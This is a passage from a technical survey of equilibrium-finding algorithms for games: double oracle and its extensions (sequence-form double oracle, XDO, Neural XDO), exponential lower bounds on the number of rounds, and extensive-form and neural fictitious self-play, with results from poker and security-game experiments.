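Anagnostides and colleagues found a potential game with $n$ players and two actions each in which fictitious play takes a number of rounds doubly exponential in $n$ to converge. Regularisation solves this problem in zero-sum games but not in potential games. In general games, low regret leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium that allows the players' choices to depend on one another. In two-player potential games with $m$ actions each, follow-the-regularised-leader can still need a number of rounds exponential in $m \log m$ to come close to a Nash equilibrium.

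## Double oracle: solving a small game and adding best responses, from 2003

Fictitious play gives every past choice the same weight, so a bad early choice loses influence only as later ones outnumber it. Double oracle also stores past policies, but in each round it calculates from scratch how often to use each one. McMahan, Gordon and Blum developed it in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003) for a robot that must cross a room while an adversary watches with hidden sensors.

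### Planning against hidden sensors

The robot has a map and knows what a sensor would see from each possible position. It does not know where the adversary has put the sensors, and it cannot detect them on the way. The sensor placement determines the cost of passing through each part of the map. The robot chooses a path to minimize its total cost and the adversary chooses a placement to maximize that cost, so this is a zero-sum game.

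If the robot knew the probability of each sensor placement, it could average the costs and run a standard shortest-path algorithm, which is fast even on a large map. But an adversary who could predict the path would put a sensor beside it, so the robot has to randomise. In one example, a hall set up for robot laser tag, at equilibrium the robot mixes several paths to three goals, and the adversary puts 99% of the probability on four placements.

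A payoff table for this game would need a row for every path, which is far too many. A linear program can solve the game without listing the paths, but it has a constraint for every possible move from every location and doesn't use the fast shortest-path algorithm. McMahan, Gordon and Blum wanted a method that used this algorithm. They assumed only that each player has an oracle, a procedure that returns a best response to any mixture of strategies the opponent might use.

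An oracle for the robot alone is enough if the adversary has few options. But two sensors and 100 possible locations give 4,950 placements, each with a long list of costs. On the finest map, 32 such lists took up about 236 megabytes. With a second oracle for the adversary, the algorithm only has to store the placements that this oracle returns.

### The algorithm

Each player starts with a population of one arbitrary policy. Call the populations $X$ and $Y$. Each round has four steps:

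1. Find an equilibrium $(x_t, y_t)$ of the restricted game, in which the players may mix only the policies in $X$ and $Y$.
2. Search the full game for a best response to $y_t$ and a best response to $x_t$.
3. If neither response earns its player more than the restricted equilibrium does, stop and return $(x_t, y_t)$.
4. Otherwise add the responses to $X$ and $Y$.

Step 1 is a small linear program. The first player chooses a probability $p(x)$ for each stored policy so as to maximise a number $w$, subject to

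$$\sum_{x \in X} p(x)\,u(x,y) \ge w \quad \text{for every } y \in Y.$$

The solution guarantees the first player at least $w$ against every policy in $Y$. The first player might get less than $w$ against a policy outside $Y$, and step 2 checks for such a policy.

The best responses also bound the value $v$ of the full game:

$$\min_{y'} u(x_t, y') \;\le\; v \;\le\; \max_{x'} u(x', y_t).$$

The difference between the two bounds is the duality gap of $(x_t, y_t)$, so each round gives a measure of exploitability without extra computation, and the algorithm can stop early once the gap is small enough. The gap of the latest pair may rise between rounds, but old bounds remain valid because $v$ doesn't change. One can therefore pair the $x_t$ that gave the best lower bound with the $y_t$ that gave the best upper bound, even if they come from different rounds, and the gap of this pair never rises.

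McMahan and colleagues derived the method from Benders' decomposition, a 1962 technique for splitting up large linear programs. Similar ideas appeared at the same time in research on co-evolution, where populations of programs evolve against each other and tend to lose traits that later become useful again. Bighashdel and colleagues cite the 2003 "Nash memory", which stores an equilibrium mixture of the traits found so far.

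### Why it stops at an equilibrium

Let $w_t = u(x_t, y_t)$ be the value of the restricted game in round $t$. Suppose the first player's best response to $y_t$ is already in $X$. No policy in $X$ earns more than $w_t$ against $y_t$, because $(x_t, y_t)$ is an equilibrium of the restricted game. So the best response earns $w_t$, and no policy in the full game earns more against $y_t$. If the same is true of the second player, neither player can gain by deviating, and $(x_t, y_t)$ is an equilibrium of the full game.

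This also shows that the algorithm must stop. In every round except the last, at least one of the two responses earns more than the restricted equilibrium. Such a response cannot already be in the population, so each of these rounds adds at least one new policy. If the players have $n_1$ and $n_2$ deterministic policies, there are at most $n_1 + n_2$ rounds. At worst, the populations grow to include every deterministic policy, and the last linear program solves the full game.

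In rock-paper-scissors, starting from "rock", the algorithm does reach this worst case:

| Round | Both populations | Restricted equilibrium | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | 1/3 each | Any | 0 |

The first two rounds match those of iterated best response, which would then return to rock. Double oracle keeps rock and paper in its populations, so it can solve the whole game exactly in round 3. It also solves the version in which rock beating scissors is worth 2, where averaging the iterated best responses failed.

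The table also shows that exploitability can stay at its maximum until the last missing action is added, then drop to zero.

### When few policies are enough

Double oracle is worth using only if it stops long before the populations contain every policy. It cannot stop until they contain all the policies that some equilibrium mixes, so it can stop early only if some equilibrium mixes only a few of them.

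Many games have such an equilibrium because one player has few options. Any zero-sum game with a finite payoff table has an equilibrium in which the number of policies each player mixes is no larger than the number available to the player with fewer options. A robot facing 32 possible sensor placements therefore needs at most 32 paths, however many paths the map contains. McMahan and colleagues' results fit this well. They solved the 32-placement problem on the same map at three resolutions, from 2,430 grid cells to 60,794, and double oracle took 15, 14 and 15 rounds. With 328 placements on the coarsest grid, it took 47 rounds.

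The double oracle algorithm was also much faster than the direct linear program. On the coarsest grid with 32 placements, it took 1.9 seconds instead of 56.8. On a finer grid with 92 placements, it took 18 seconds instead of nearly two and a half hours, although the linear-programming software ran short of memory, which exaggerates the difference.

Security planners were early users. After the 2008 attacks, the Mumbai police began placing inspection checkpoints on the city's roads. In *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs*, Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues (2011) modelled this as a game in which the police choose which roads to block and an attacker chooses a route to one of several targets. Their map of southern Mumbai had 252 junctions, with at least $10^{12}$ possible routes and about $10^{10}$ ways to place four checkpoints. Double oracle found an exact equilibrium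 in about nine and a half hours with four checkpoints and in 17 seconds with one.

They tested the algorithm on an artificial network with two checkpoints, in which all 50 junctions were connected to one another. It came within 1% of the highest target value after about 210 rounds and found the exact solution after about 310. Such a network has at least $2^{48}$ routes, so the attacker's population contained only a tiny fraction of them.

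Best responses are hard to compute in this game, unlike in the robot problem. Finding one is NP-hard for both the police and the attacker, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Jain, Conitzer and Tambe, in *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks* (2013), avoided much of this computation. In each round, their program first tries a quick greedy search for a response that improves on the restricted equilibrium, and runs the exact search only if the greedy one fails. The termination proof still holds, because any improving response must be new and the algorithm stops only after an exact search. They also started the populations with good policies for the most valuable target. With these changes, they solved the game for the whole city, which has 9,503 junctions and 20,416 streets.

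### A game that takes exponentially many rounds

Double oracle can be slow to find an equilibrium even when that equilibrium uses few policies. Zhang and Sandholm gave the first exponential lower bounds on the number of rounds in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024). In their main example, each player picks a whole number from 0 to $n-1$. Equal numbers score 0. Otherwise the player with the bigger number wins 1, or 2 if it is bigger by exactly one.

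In the only equilibrium, both players pick $n-1$. If both populations start with only 0, the best response is 1, which wins 2, while every other number wins at most 1. In the next round, 1 beats 0 in the restricted game, so both players pick 1, and the best response is 2. Each round adds only the next number, so the algorithm needs $n$ rounds to reach an equilibrium made up of a single policy. Exploitability is 2, the worst possible score, in every round but the last.

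Other starting points don't help much. Let $j$ be the highest number that the opponent's mixture uses. Every number above $j$ beats the whole mixture, but only $j+1$ also earns the extra point against $j$, so no best response is higher than $j+1$. The largest number in either population can therefore rise by at most one per round. If the players start from random numbers, the expected number of rounds is still proportional to $n$.

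The number of rounds is linear in the number of policies, as the general bound allows, but it can be exponential in the number of states if the game is described compactly. Let $n = 2^k$, and let the players write their numbers in binary, one digit at a time from the left, without seeing each other's digits. To work out the score, it is enough to track whether the numbers are equal so far, whether one may still turn out to be exactly one ahead, and whether one is already further ahead. Two numbers differ by one only if, after the digits they share, one continues 1000… and the other 0111…, so the game needs only a handful of states per digit. With 20 digits it has roughly a hundred states, and double oracle started from 0 takes $2^{20}$ rounds, or about a million.

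In practice, double oracle usually does much better. Zhang and Sandholm note that it often reaches strong policies within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games too large to enumerate. The bigger-number game is hard because each best response only just beats the current mixture. A policy that would win against everything is available from the start, but it earns less against that mixture.

### How much depends on ties

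A restricted game can have several equilibria, and a mixture can have several best responses. The algorithm doesn't specify which to use. As with fictitious play, some of the slow runs exist only if these choices are as unhelpful as possible. In the bigger-number game they are always unique, so the slow run does not depend on bad luck. Zhang and Sandholm's other examples need more help:

| Game | Type | Policies per player in the smallest equilibrium | Choices that must be adversarial |
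|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a $k$-digit binary string | Zero-sum, fully observed | $2^k$, up to a constant factor in the exponent | None |
| Bigger number | Zero-sum, partly observed | 1 | None |
| Bigger number, every win worth 1 | Zero-sum, fully observed | 1 | Best responses |
| Score by going one higher | Not zero-sum, tree | 1 | Start and restricted equilibria |
| One of $k$ small games, drawn at random | Zero-sum, fully observed, tree | 2 | Start, restricted equilibria and best responses |

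Double oracle is slow on the string-guessing game only when an exact equilibrium is required, because every exact equilibrium mixes exponentially many strings. It gets within $\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium after a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. In the third game, every higher number is an equally good response, and an adversary breaks the tie by always choosing the next number up. An oracle that broke ties at random would, on average, jump about half the remaining distance to the top each time.

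The last two games are in tree form, meaning each state can arise in only one way. Poker is usually written in this form, but the binary-number game isn't, because many different pairs of digits lead to the same state. For zero-sum games in tree form, Zhang and Sandholm's exponential bound assumes that an adversary makes every choice the algorithm doesn't specify, including the starting policies. They left open whether any of these assumptions can be dropped.

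The tree-form zero-sum example also seems to depend on the second player adding best responses that earn no more than their current mixture. A version of double oracle that adds a response only if it improves the payoff by some minimum amount would avoid this particular problem. It would make no difference in the bigger-number game, where every response improves the payoff by 2. Nobody has shown that such a threshold guarantees a polynomial number of rounds in tree-form games.

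### Recombining behaviour with sequences

One source of exponential growth is that double oracle treats each policy as indivisible. *XDO* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two rooms, each containing a game of rock-paper-scissors. The first player chooses a room, and both players see the choice before playing the game inside. A policy for the second player must name an action for each room, so there are nine possible policies, such as rock in both rooms, or rock in the first and paper in the second. With 10 rooms there would be $3^{10}$, or 59,049.

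Three of the nine policies are enough for the second player's equilibrium strategy: rock in both rooms, paper in both and scissors in both, each with probability 1/3. But double oracle doesn't search for this small solution. When McAleer and colleagues ran it with exact best responses from 150 random starts, it added all nine policies in 122 runs. If the player has stored "rock in both" and "paper in both" but now needs rock in one room and paper in the other, the algorithm must add that combination as a new policy.

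*An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2014) had already avoided this problem with a sequence-form double oracle, which adds sequences instead of whole policies. A sequence is a list of one player's own actions along a single path through the game. For example, "rock in room 1" is a sequence that doesn't specify what the player does in room 2. With 10 rooms, the second player has only 30 sequences besides the empty one.

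A mixed policy then consists of a probability for each sequence. At every information state, the probabilities of the possible continuations must add up to the probability of the sequence that led there. Researchers had known since the 1990s how to solve a zero-sum game in this form with a linear program whose size is proportional to the size of the game tree. Bošanský and colleagues start with a small set of allowed sequences, solve that restricted game, and then add the sequences that the best responses use. Once two sequences are in the restricted game, the linear program can combine them freely.

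This creates two complications that don't arise with whole policies. The solution may not specify actions for parts of the tree outside the restricted game, so each player also has a default policy, such as always taking the first action on the list. Play in the restricted game may also reach a point where the player to move has no allowed action, so the algorithm has to give that point a temporary value.

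Setting this value too high can lead the algorithm to a wrong answer. Suppose the first player must move at such a point, and their only real options lose 2 or 3. If the algorithm scored the point as 0, the first player would have no reason to add either option. Bošanský and colleagues instead assume that the player to move follows the default policy from there and that the opponent responds as well as possible. This can undervalue the point for the player to move, but never overvalue it. If a better continuation exists and would change the solution, a best response will find it and add it to the restricted game.

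With these values, they proved that the algorithm ends at an exact equilibrium. Until then, it adds at least one new sequence each time it checks both players, so the number of rounds is at most proportional to the number of sequences. The number of sequences grows at most linearly with the size of the game tree, whereas the number of whole policies can grow exponentially.

Their experiments compared the method with the linear program for the complete game. These are the results for the version that was usually fastest, which in each round updates only the player whose bound is further from the restricted game's value:

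| Game | Full linear program | Sequence-form double oracle | Rounds | Share of each player's sequences used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border patrol against an evader | 352 s | 21 s | 209 | 13% and 0.25% |
| Tic-tac-toe with hidden moves | Out of memory | 4.9 hours | 591 | 0.65% and 0.20% |
| Simplified poker | 278 s | 183 s | 267 | 1.75% and 1.76% |

Poker was the least favourable of the three. When Bošanský and colleagues added more bet sizes, double oracle was generally slower than the full linear program, although it solved the largest version, on which the linear program ran out of memory. As the games grew, their equilibria used a smaller share of the sequences, but this was not enough to make the method fast. The researchers suspected, but did not prove, that double oracle suits long games better than broad ones because a best response in a long game adds many useful actions at once.

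### XDO: mixing at every information state

XDO (extensive-form double oracle) recombines behaviour more simply. It stores whole policies but uses them only to decide which actions the restricted game allows. At each information state, a player may choose any action that at least one of their stored policies would choose there. If the population contains "rock in both rooms" and "paper in both rooms", the restricted game also allows rock in one room and paper in the other. Adding "scissors in both rooms" allows all nine combinations.

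McAleer and colleagues solve the restricted game with a form of counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm that adjusts the action probabilities at each information state separately. They then compute best responses in the full game as before. A best response that uses only allowed actions is already a policy in the restricted game, so it cannot improve on the equilibrium there. Every improving response therefore adds a new action in at least one information state. If the restricted solution is within $\varepsilon_2$ of equilibrium and the best responses are within $\varepsilon_1$ of optimal, the final policies are within $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$ of equilibrium in the full game.

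The bound on the number of rounds follows from counting actions. Suppose each player has $I$ information states with $A$ actions at each. The initial policies supply one action per state, so XDO can add at most $I(A-1)$ more for each player. It therefore takes at most

$$2I(A-1) + 1$$

rounds, while the general guarantee for ordinary double oracle is $2A^I$. With 10 information states and three actions, the bounds are 41 and 118,098. XDO can do better still, because one response may add actions at many states. If chance draws one of several identical matching games with $n$ actions each, XDO finishes within $2n$ rounds, however many games there are.

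These figures are upper bounds, and ordinary double oracle may finish in far fewer rounds than its bound allows. For a slightly altered version of the matching games, with $k$ games that each have a different equilibrium, McAleer and colleagues prove only that it needs at least $k(n-1)+1$ rounds. Zhang and Sandholm's tree-form zero-sum game shows a clearer gap between double oracle and XDO. With $k = 20$, an adversary can make double oracle run for more than 500,000 rounds, but XDO must finish within 41 because each player has only 20 information states with two actions each.

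In the bigger-number game, however, a player's information state includes all the digits they have already written, so the compact game unfolds into a tree with $2^k$ branches for each player. Sequence-form double oracle and XDO avoid the growth that comes from combining behaviour across a tree, but the tree itself still grows exponentially in $k$, and so does a bound that is linear in its size.

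### What XDO gains in practice

The main experiment used Leduc poker, a small game with six cards and two betting rounds. After 7 rounds, XDO was less exploitable than ordinary double oracle was after 150. It reached an exploitability of 0.05, in the halved convention, in less than a twentieth of the rounds that double oracle needed. Sequence-form double oracle also took more rounds than XDO, because it adds fewer actions at a time.

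Counting rounds makes XDO look faster than it is, however, because solving its restricted game can take most of the running time. The restricted game is a tree that may grow as large as the original. If the equilibrium requires most of the available actions, solving the full game from the beginning is quicker.

McAleer and colleagues therefore also counted the game states that each algorithm visited. They used a version of Leduc poker with two identical copies of every action, where an algorithm can save work by ignoring the copies. XDO reached lower exploitability than counterfactual regret minimisation on the full game after visiting the same number of states. Part of this advantage arose because the oracle always broke ties the same way and so seldom added the copies. XDO was still ahead with random tie-breaking, but by less. It also did better in Oshi-Zumo, a bidding game, though its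 lead over the strongest version of counterfactual regret minimisation was smaller there.

Neural XDO extends the method to games too large for tables by using reinforcement learning to train a neural network as each approximate best response. At each information state in the restricted game, the player chooses a stored network instead of an action from a list, and that network picks the next action. The player can switch networks at the next information state, so the networks' behaviour can still be recombined. This also works when actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a wheel, because the list of networks is finite.

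McAleer and colleagues compared Neural XDO with policy-space response oracles, which is ordinary double oracle with learned best responses, and with neural fictitious self-play, which trains a network to imitate the average policy. Neural XDO had the lowest exploitability in a Leduc variant with 20 copies of each action, though by a smaller margin than in the tabular experiments. It also beat policy-space response oracles in a game where the players adjust 2 or 16 continuous parameters, one trying to raise a complicated function and the other to lower it. Exploitability in that game was measured with a trained opponent, which gives only a lower bound.

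The linear bound applies to Neural XDO only if training finds nearly optimal responses and nearly solves each restricted game, which current methods cannot guarantee. Solving the restricted games also took a large share of the training experience. Each round adds another network to choose from at every information state, so after many rounds the restricted game could become harder to solve than the original.

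## Fictitious self-play in sequential games, 2015 and 2016

Brown's version of fictitious play scores every deterministic policy, and a game with several moves can have too many to score. In Kuhn's poker, the first player has three plans for each card: bet, pass and then fold to a bet, or pass and then call. That gives 27 policies with three cards and about 1.6 million with thirteen, although a player with thirteen possible cards would face only 26 different decisions. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) showed how to run fictitious play on individual decisions instead of whole policies, first exactly and then by learning from sampled games. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) followed in 2016.

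### Why one cannot just average the action probabilities

The average policy in fictitious play is a mixture, so the player draws one past policy at the start of the game and uses it throughout. Storing this mixture as a single policy requires action probabilities at every information state. Simply averaging the probabilities that the past policies give at a state is wrong if some of them reach that state more often than others.

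Suppose the first player in Kuhn's poker holds the 2 and uses each of two policies in half of the hands. Policy A always opens with a pass and folds to a bet. Policy B opens with a pass one time in ten and calls if the opponent then bets. If the opponent bets after every pass, then in 200 hands policy A faces 100 bets and folds each time, while policy B faces 10 and calls each time. The player therefore calls 10 of the 110 bets, or 1/11, rather than the 1/2 given by averaging the two policies' calling probabilities.

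The correct formula weights each policy by how often it gets to the information state. Let $x_\pi(s)$ be the product of the probabilities with which policy $\pi$ chooses the player's own actions on the way to $s$. This is the realisation probability. If the mixture chooses policy $\pi_k$ with probability $\lambda_k$, that policy's weight at $s$ is $w_k = \lambda_k x_{\pi_k}(s)$. For two policies, the equivalent single policy is

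$$\sigma(s,a) = \frac{w_1\,\pi_1(s,a) + w_2\,\pi_2(s,a)}{w_1 + w_2}.$$

In the example, the realisation probabilities are 1 and 1/10, so the probability of calling is

$$\frac{\tfrac12 \cdot 1 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac1{10} \cdot 1}{\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac1{10}} = \frac{0.05}{0.55} = \frac{1}{11}.$$

The formula leaves out the deal and the opponent's actions because they affect both policies equally. The answer would still be 1/11 if the opponent bet only half the time.

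With either method, the player opens with a pass 55% of the time, because both policies always reach the first decision. With the correct average, the player passes and then calls in 5% of hands, the same as with the mixture. The naive average raises that share to 27.5%.

Kuhn proved in 1953 that every mixture has an equivalent single policy of this kind, as long as the player never forgets what they have seen and done. The two are realisation-equivalent, meaning they lead to the same distribution of outcomes against any opponent.

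### Exact fictitious play on the game tree

Heinrich and colleagues built this average into an algorithm called extensive-form fictitious play, or XFP. Each iteration first computes a best response $\beta$ to the opponent's average policy, by working backwards through the game tree. It then adds $\beta$ to the player's own average $\pi_t$ with weight $\alpha = 1/(t+1)$:

$$\pi_{t+1}(s) = \pi_t(s) + \frac{\alpha\, x_\beta(s)}{(1-\alpha)\,x_{\pi_t}(s) + \alpha\, x_\beta(s)}\,\big(\beta(s) - \pi_t(s)\big).$$

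For a deterministic best response, $x_\beta(s)$ is either 0 or 1. If it is 0, the response never goes to $s$ and the average policy at $s$ does not change. If it is 1 and the old average rarely went to $s$, the change can be large. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $x_{\pi_t}(s) = 0.1$, the fraction is $0.1/0.19$, or about 53%, so the new policy accounts for more than half of the player's visits to $s$ even though it makes up only a tenth of the mixture.

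XFP's averages are realisation-equivalent to those of ordinary fictitious play, so they converge to equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. The work per iteration is proportional to the size of the game tree rather than the number of policies. XFP also converges slowly on the payoff tables where ordinary fictitious play does, because a payoff table is a game with one decision per player.

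An earlier method, published by Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth in 1996, used the same weight $1/(t+1)$ at every information state, which amounts to the naive average. Heinrich and colleagues ran this method and XFP in Leduc poker, five times each for 400,000 iterations. The earlier method behaved erratically, and XFP reliably ended much closer to equilibrium.

### Learning the best response and the average from play

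XFP must visit the whole game tree in every iteration, including situations that almost never arise. Fictitious self-play, the second algorithm in the 2015 paper, replaces both of XFP's steps with machine learning on sampled games.

Reinforcement learning supplies the best response. When the opponent's policy is fixed, its actions are another source of chance, like the shuffle, and the player faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Heinrich and colleagues used a form of Q-learning, which estimates the payoff of each action if the player acts as well as possible afterwards. It can learn from games the player played using a different policy, and it needs no model of the rules or the opponent.

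The learner also doesn't have to start from scratch in each iteration. If its current policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best response to the old average, it is within $(1-\alpha)\varepsilon + \alpha R$ of the best response to the new average, where $R$ is the range of possible payoffs. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the opponent changes less between iterations, so the learner has less to relearn.

The average comes from supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce recorded examples. The player plays whole games with each past best response, equally often and against the same opponent, and records the action taken at each information state. In 2015 the model just counted these actions. This method doesn't require computing realisation probabilities, because a policy that reaches a state more often leaves more records there. In the poker example, counting the actions recorded for the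 110 bets would give the correct calling rate of 1/11.

Heinrich and colleagues gave each algorithm 300 seconds per game. XFP was clearly better in ordinary Leduc poker, but it learned more slowly than fictitious self-play in a version with 60 cards. They also tried the last betting round of limit Texas hold'em as a separate game, with about 10 million states but only about 4,000 information states. In one version of this game, an expert player supplied realistic probabilities for the hands that each side might hold. Fictitious self-play had an exploitability of 0.055 in that version after 30 seconds, while XFP was still above 0.13 after 300 (both figures halved to match the convention used here). XFP did about equally well whether the hands were realistic or uniformly random, but fictitious self-play did over 40% better with realistic hands because it samples likely situations most often.

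### Neural fictitious self-play

Counting actions separately at each information state doesn't work in a game with trillions of information states. Heinrich and Silver's *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) therefore introduced neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which uses neural networks that can generalise between similar states. Each agent has two networks. The first, $Q$, estimates the value of each action, and choosing the action with the highest value gives an approximate best response. The second, $\Pi$, represents the agent's average policy by outputting a probability for each action.

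All agents learn at the same time by playing one another. In each game, an agent does the following:

1. It decides which policy to use for the whole game: the best response with probability $\eta$, or the average policy with probability $1-\eta$.
2. It stores every step in a reinforcement-learning memory, as the information state, the action, the reward and the next information state.
3. If it is using the best response, it also stores the information state and action in a supervised-learning memory.
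4. At regular intervals, it trains $Q$ on samples from the first memory and $\Pi$ on samples from the second.

Training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the reward plus the highest estimated value at the next state. It adjusts $\Pi$ to minimise the average of $-\log \Pi(s,a)$ over the stored actions. If $\Pi$ fitted its data perfectly, $\Pi(s,a)$ would equal the share of stored visits to $s$ in which the agent chose $a$. This share is the realisation-weighted average only if the agent keeps one policy for the whole game.

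The $Q$ network would not be enough on its own, because its policy is deterministic apart from some random exploration, and equilibrium play in poker has to be random. It also changes constantly, so earlier best responses would be lost. The second network preserves a record of them without storing every old version of the $Q$ network.

The two memories discard old data differently. The reinforcement-learning memory should reflect how the opponents play now, so new steps overwrite the oldest ones. The supervised-learning memory should cover the agent's whole history, because fictitious play gives every past best response equal weight. It can't hold everything, so NFSP uses reservoir sampling. Once a memory with $K$ places is full, the $n$-th record enters with probability $K/n$ and replaces a randomly chosen one. Every record so far then has the same chance, $K/n$, of being in the memory.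 After 20 million records, a reservoir with 2 million places holds about a tenth of the records from every period, whereas a sliding window of the same size would hold only the most recent tenth.

The anticipatory parameter $\eta$ is the probability that an agent plays a game with its best response instead of its average policy. Agents that all learn at once need to mix the two. If they always used their average policies, each could learn a best response to the others' averages, as fictitious play requires, but no agent would play its own best response, so there would be no new data to train $\Pi$. If they always used their best responses, each would again be learning against the others' latest policies. Heinrich and Silver set $\eta = 0.1$. With two players, both then use their average policies in 81% of games, and both use their best responses in only 1%.

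The opponent is therefore not exactly the average policy but the mixture

$$(1-\eta)\,\pi + \eta\,\beta = \pi + \eta\,(\beta - \pi).$$

In fictitious play, the average moves towards $\beta$ next, so this mixture is a rough forecast of the future average. Shamma and Arslan showed in 2005 that responding to such a forecast can make a continuous-time version of fictitious play more stable, if $\eta$ suits the game.

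### Leduc poker and what happened without each part

In Leduc poker, NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06, which XFP typically reaches after about 1,000 iterations. For comparison, *BluffJAX* (2026), a library of imperfect-information games, gives 2.37 for a uniformly random policy. Heinrich and Silver define exploitability as the average payoff of the two best responses (the halved convention), but their next sentence, on what exploitability guarantees, doesn't fit that definition.

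The network received only the cards and the betting history, as a list of 30 numbers, and had one hidden layer of 64 units. Larger networks did better. Heinrich and Silver then changed one part at a time, and also tried deep Q-learning, which is NFSP with $\eta = 1$:

| Version | Result in Leduc poker |
|---|---|
| NFSP with reservoir sampling and $\eta = 0.1$ | Exploitability fell to 0.06 |
| Sliding window in the supervised-learning memory | Diverged |
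| Reservoir that favours recent records | Noisy |
| $\eta = 0.5$ | Stopped improving early |
| Deep Q-learning, latest policy | Highly exploitable |
| Deep Q-learning, average policy | Did not approach equilibrium |

The sliding-window result is the clearest support for the theory. Once the window is full, the agent begins to lose its older best responses, and $\Pi$ averages only recent behaviour. In *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2018) later saw the same effect in Deep CFR, which also has to average over its whole history. With a sliding window, Deep CFR's exploitability began to rise once the memory filled, even though the memory held many iterations.

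Heinrich and Silver tuned deep Q-learning before comparing it with NFSP, trying twelve combinations of learning rate, exploration rate and memory type and keeping the best. Its latest policy was easy to exploit, as expected of a deterministic policy. Its average policy, which a second network recorded without affecting play, also failed. Averaging alone therefore did not help, and the agents have to play against the averages as well. Heinrich and Silver's explanation is that deep Q-learning agents generate all their data with their current policies, so the data cover few situations and change abruptly. An NFSP agent mostly plays its average policy, which changes more and more slowly.

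Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern when they replaced Q-learning with a regret-based method in *Optimize Neural Fictitious Self-Play in Regret Minimization Thinking*. On its own, the method stayed highly exploitable in Leduc poker, but NFSP with this method reduced exploitability faster than the original NFSP.

These results come from one very small game, and NFSP can be slow or fail in others. *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reported that NFSP took over 10,000 iterations to converge in rock-paper-scissors and over 3,000 in matching pennies, where ordinary fictitious play took 200. In Othello on a four-by-four board, it did not approach equilibrium. Othello has no hidden information and so has a deterministic equilibrium, which suggests that the problem there was the best-response learner and not the averaging. When Zhang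 and colleagues replaced Q-learning with a tree search guided by a neural network, the algorithm did converge. Errors in the best response do not always stop progress, however. When Heinrich and Silver added random errors to XFP, it did worse but kept improving.

### Limit Texas hold'em

Two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed, was a much harder test, with over $10^{14}$ information states. Strong poker programs of the time used hand-made rules to group similar hands, then solved the resulting smaller game. NFSP learned directly from the cards and bets, encoded as 288 numbers. Heinrich and Silver tried nine configurations and chose the best, which had four hidden layers of 512 or 1,024 units. According to *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019), training took 14 GPU-days.

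They then played NFSP against the top three programs from the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition. It lost to all three, by these amounts in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Opponent | NFSP's result |
|---|---|
| escabeche | −52.1 ± 8.5 |
| SmooCT | −17.4 ± 9.0 |
| Hyperborean | −13.6 ± 9.2 |

The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. A player who always folds loses 750 on this scale, the average of half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other. Expert human players typically win 40 to 60 at high stakes online. The top half of the programs in the 2014 competition won up to 50 against one another, so Heinrich and Silver called NFSP competitive with superhuman programs. No earlier method had learned to play a poker game of this size so well from self-play without expert knowledge of poker.

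### Why the matches do not show that NFSP was near equilibrium

None of these three programs was trained to beat NFSP, so their winnings give only a lower bound on its exploitability. If the two sides take each seat equally often, escabeche's result puts the policy's exploitability at at least about 52 thousandths of a big blind, subject to sampling error. Heinrich and Silver did not measure exploitability in this game.

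Losing little to a strong opponent is especially weak evidence if that opponent is close to equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing rock breaks even against the equilibrium mixture.

In these matches, Heinrich and Silver also used a "greedy-average" policy instead of the average policy. It always takes the action with the highest probability under $\Pi$. In test matches against SmooCT during training, it lost about 20 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while the average policy lost about 50. But the convergence theory for fictitious play applies only to the average policy, and always taking the most likely action can make a good policy much more exploitable. For example, an average policy that plays rock 34% of the time and paper and scissors 33% each has an exploitability of 0.01. Its greedy version always plays rock and has an exploitability of 1. In Kuhn's poker,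 a greedy version of the second player's equilibrium policy would never bluff with the 1, because the equilibrium policy bluffs with it only 1/3 of the time. An opponent who noticed could safely fold the 2 to every bet.

Even the average policy in limit hold'em departed from fictitious play. The supervised-learning memory held 30 million records, and each new record entered with probability at least 1/4. After about 120 million records, the memory therefore gave more weight to recent behaviour than to older behaviour. This kind of reservoir had produced noisy results in Leduc poker.

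### Later tests of NFSP

The best evidence that NFSP can get close to equilibrium in a large game comes from flop hold'em, a version of limit hold'em that ends after the second betting round but still has over a billion information states. Brown and colleagues ran NFSP on this game with their own network design. After they searched over settings, its exploitability reached 23.5 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 18.5 for Deep CFR (both figures are half the exploitability summed over both players). Their NFSP also did better than the original in Leduc poker, with an exploitability of 0.037.

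In limit hold'em, however, neural fictitious self-play lost 43 thousandths of a big blind per hand to Deep CFR. It lost 40 to 55 thousandths per hand to near-equilibrium solutions of three simplified versions of the game, with larger losses against the solutions of more detailed versions. Brown and colleagues attribute the difference to fictitious play itself, which has weaker convergence guarantees than counterfactual regret minimisation and converges more slowly in practice.

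NFSP has since become mainly a baseline for newer algorithms, as in Rudolph and colleagues' 2025 comparison. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, tested it on eight small games and found that neural versions of counterfactual regret minimisation generally converged faster. They left NFSP out of their flop hold'em matches because it did poorly on the small games. The NFSP agents in *BluffJAX* keep the original design but can learn their best responses with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, instead of deep Q-learning.

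## Policy-space response oracles, 2017

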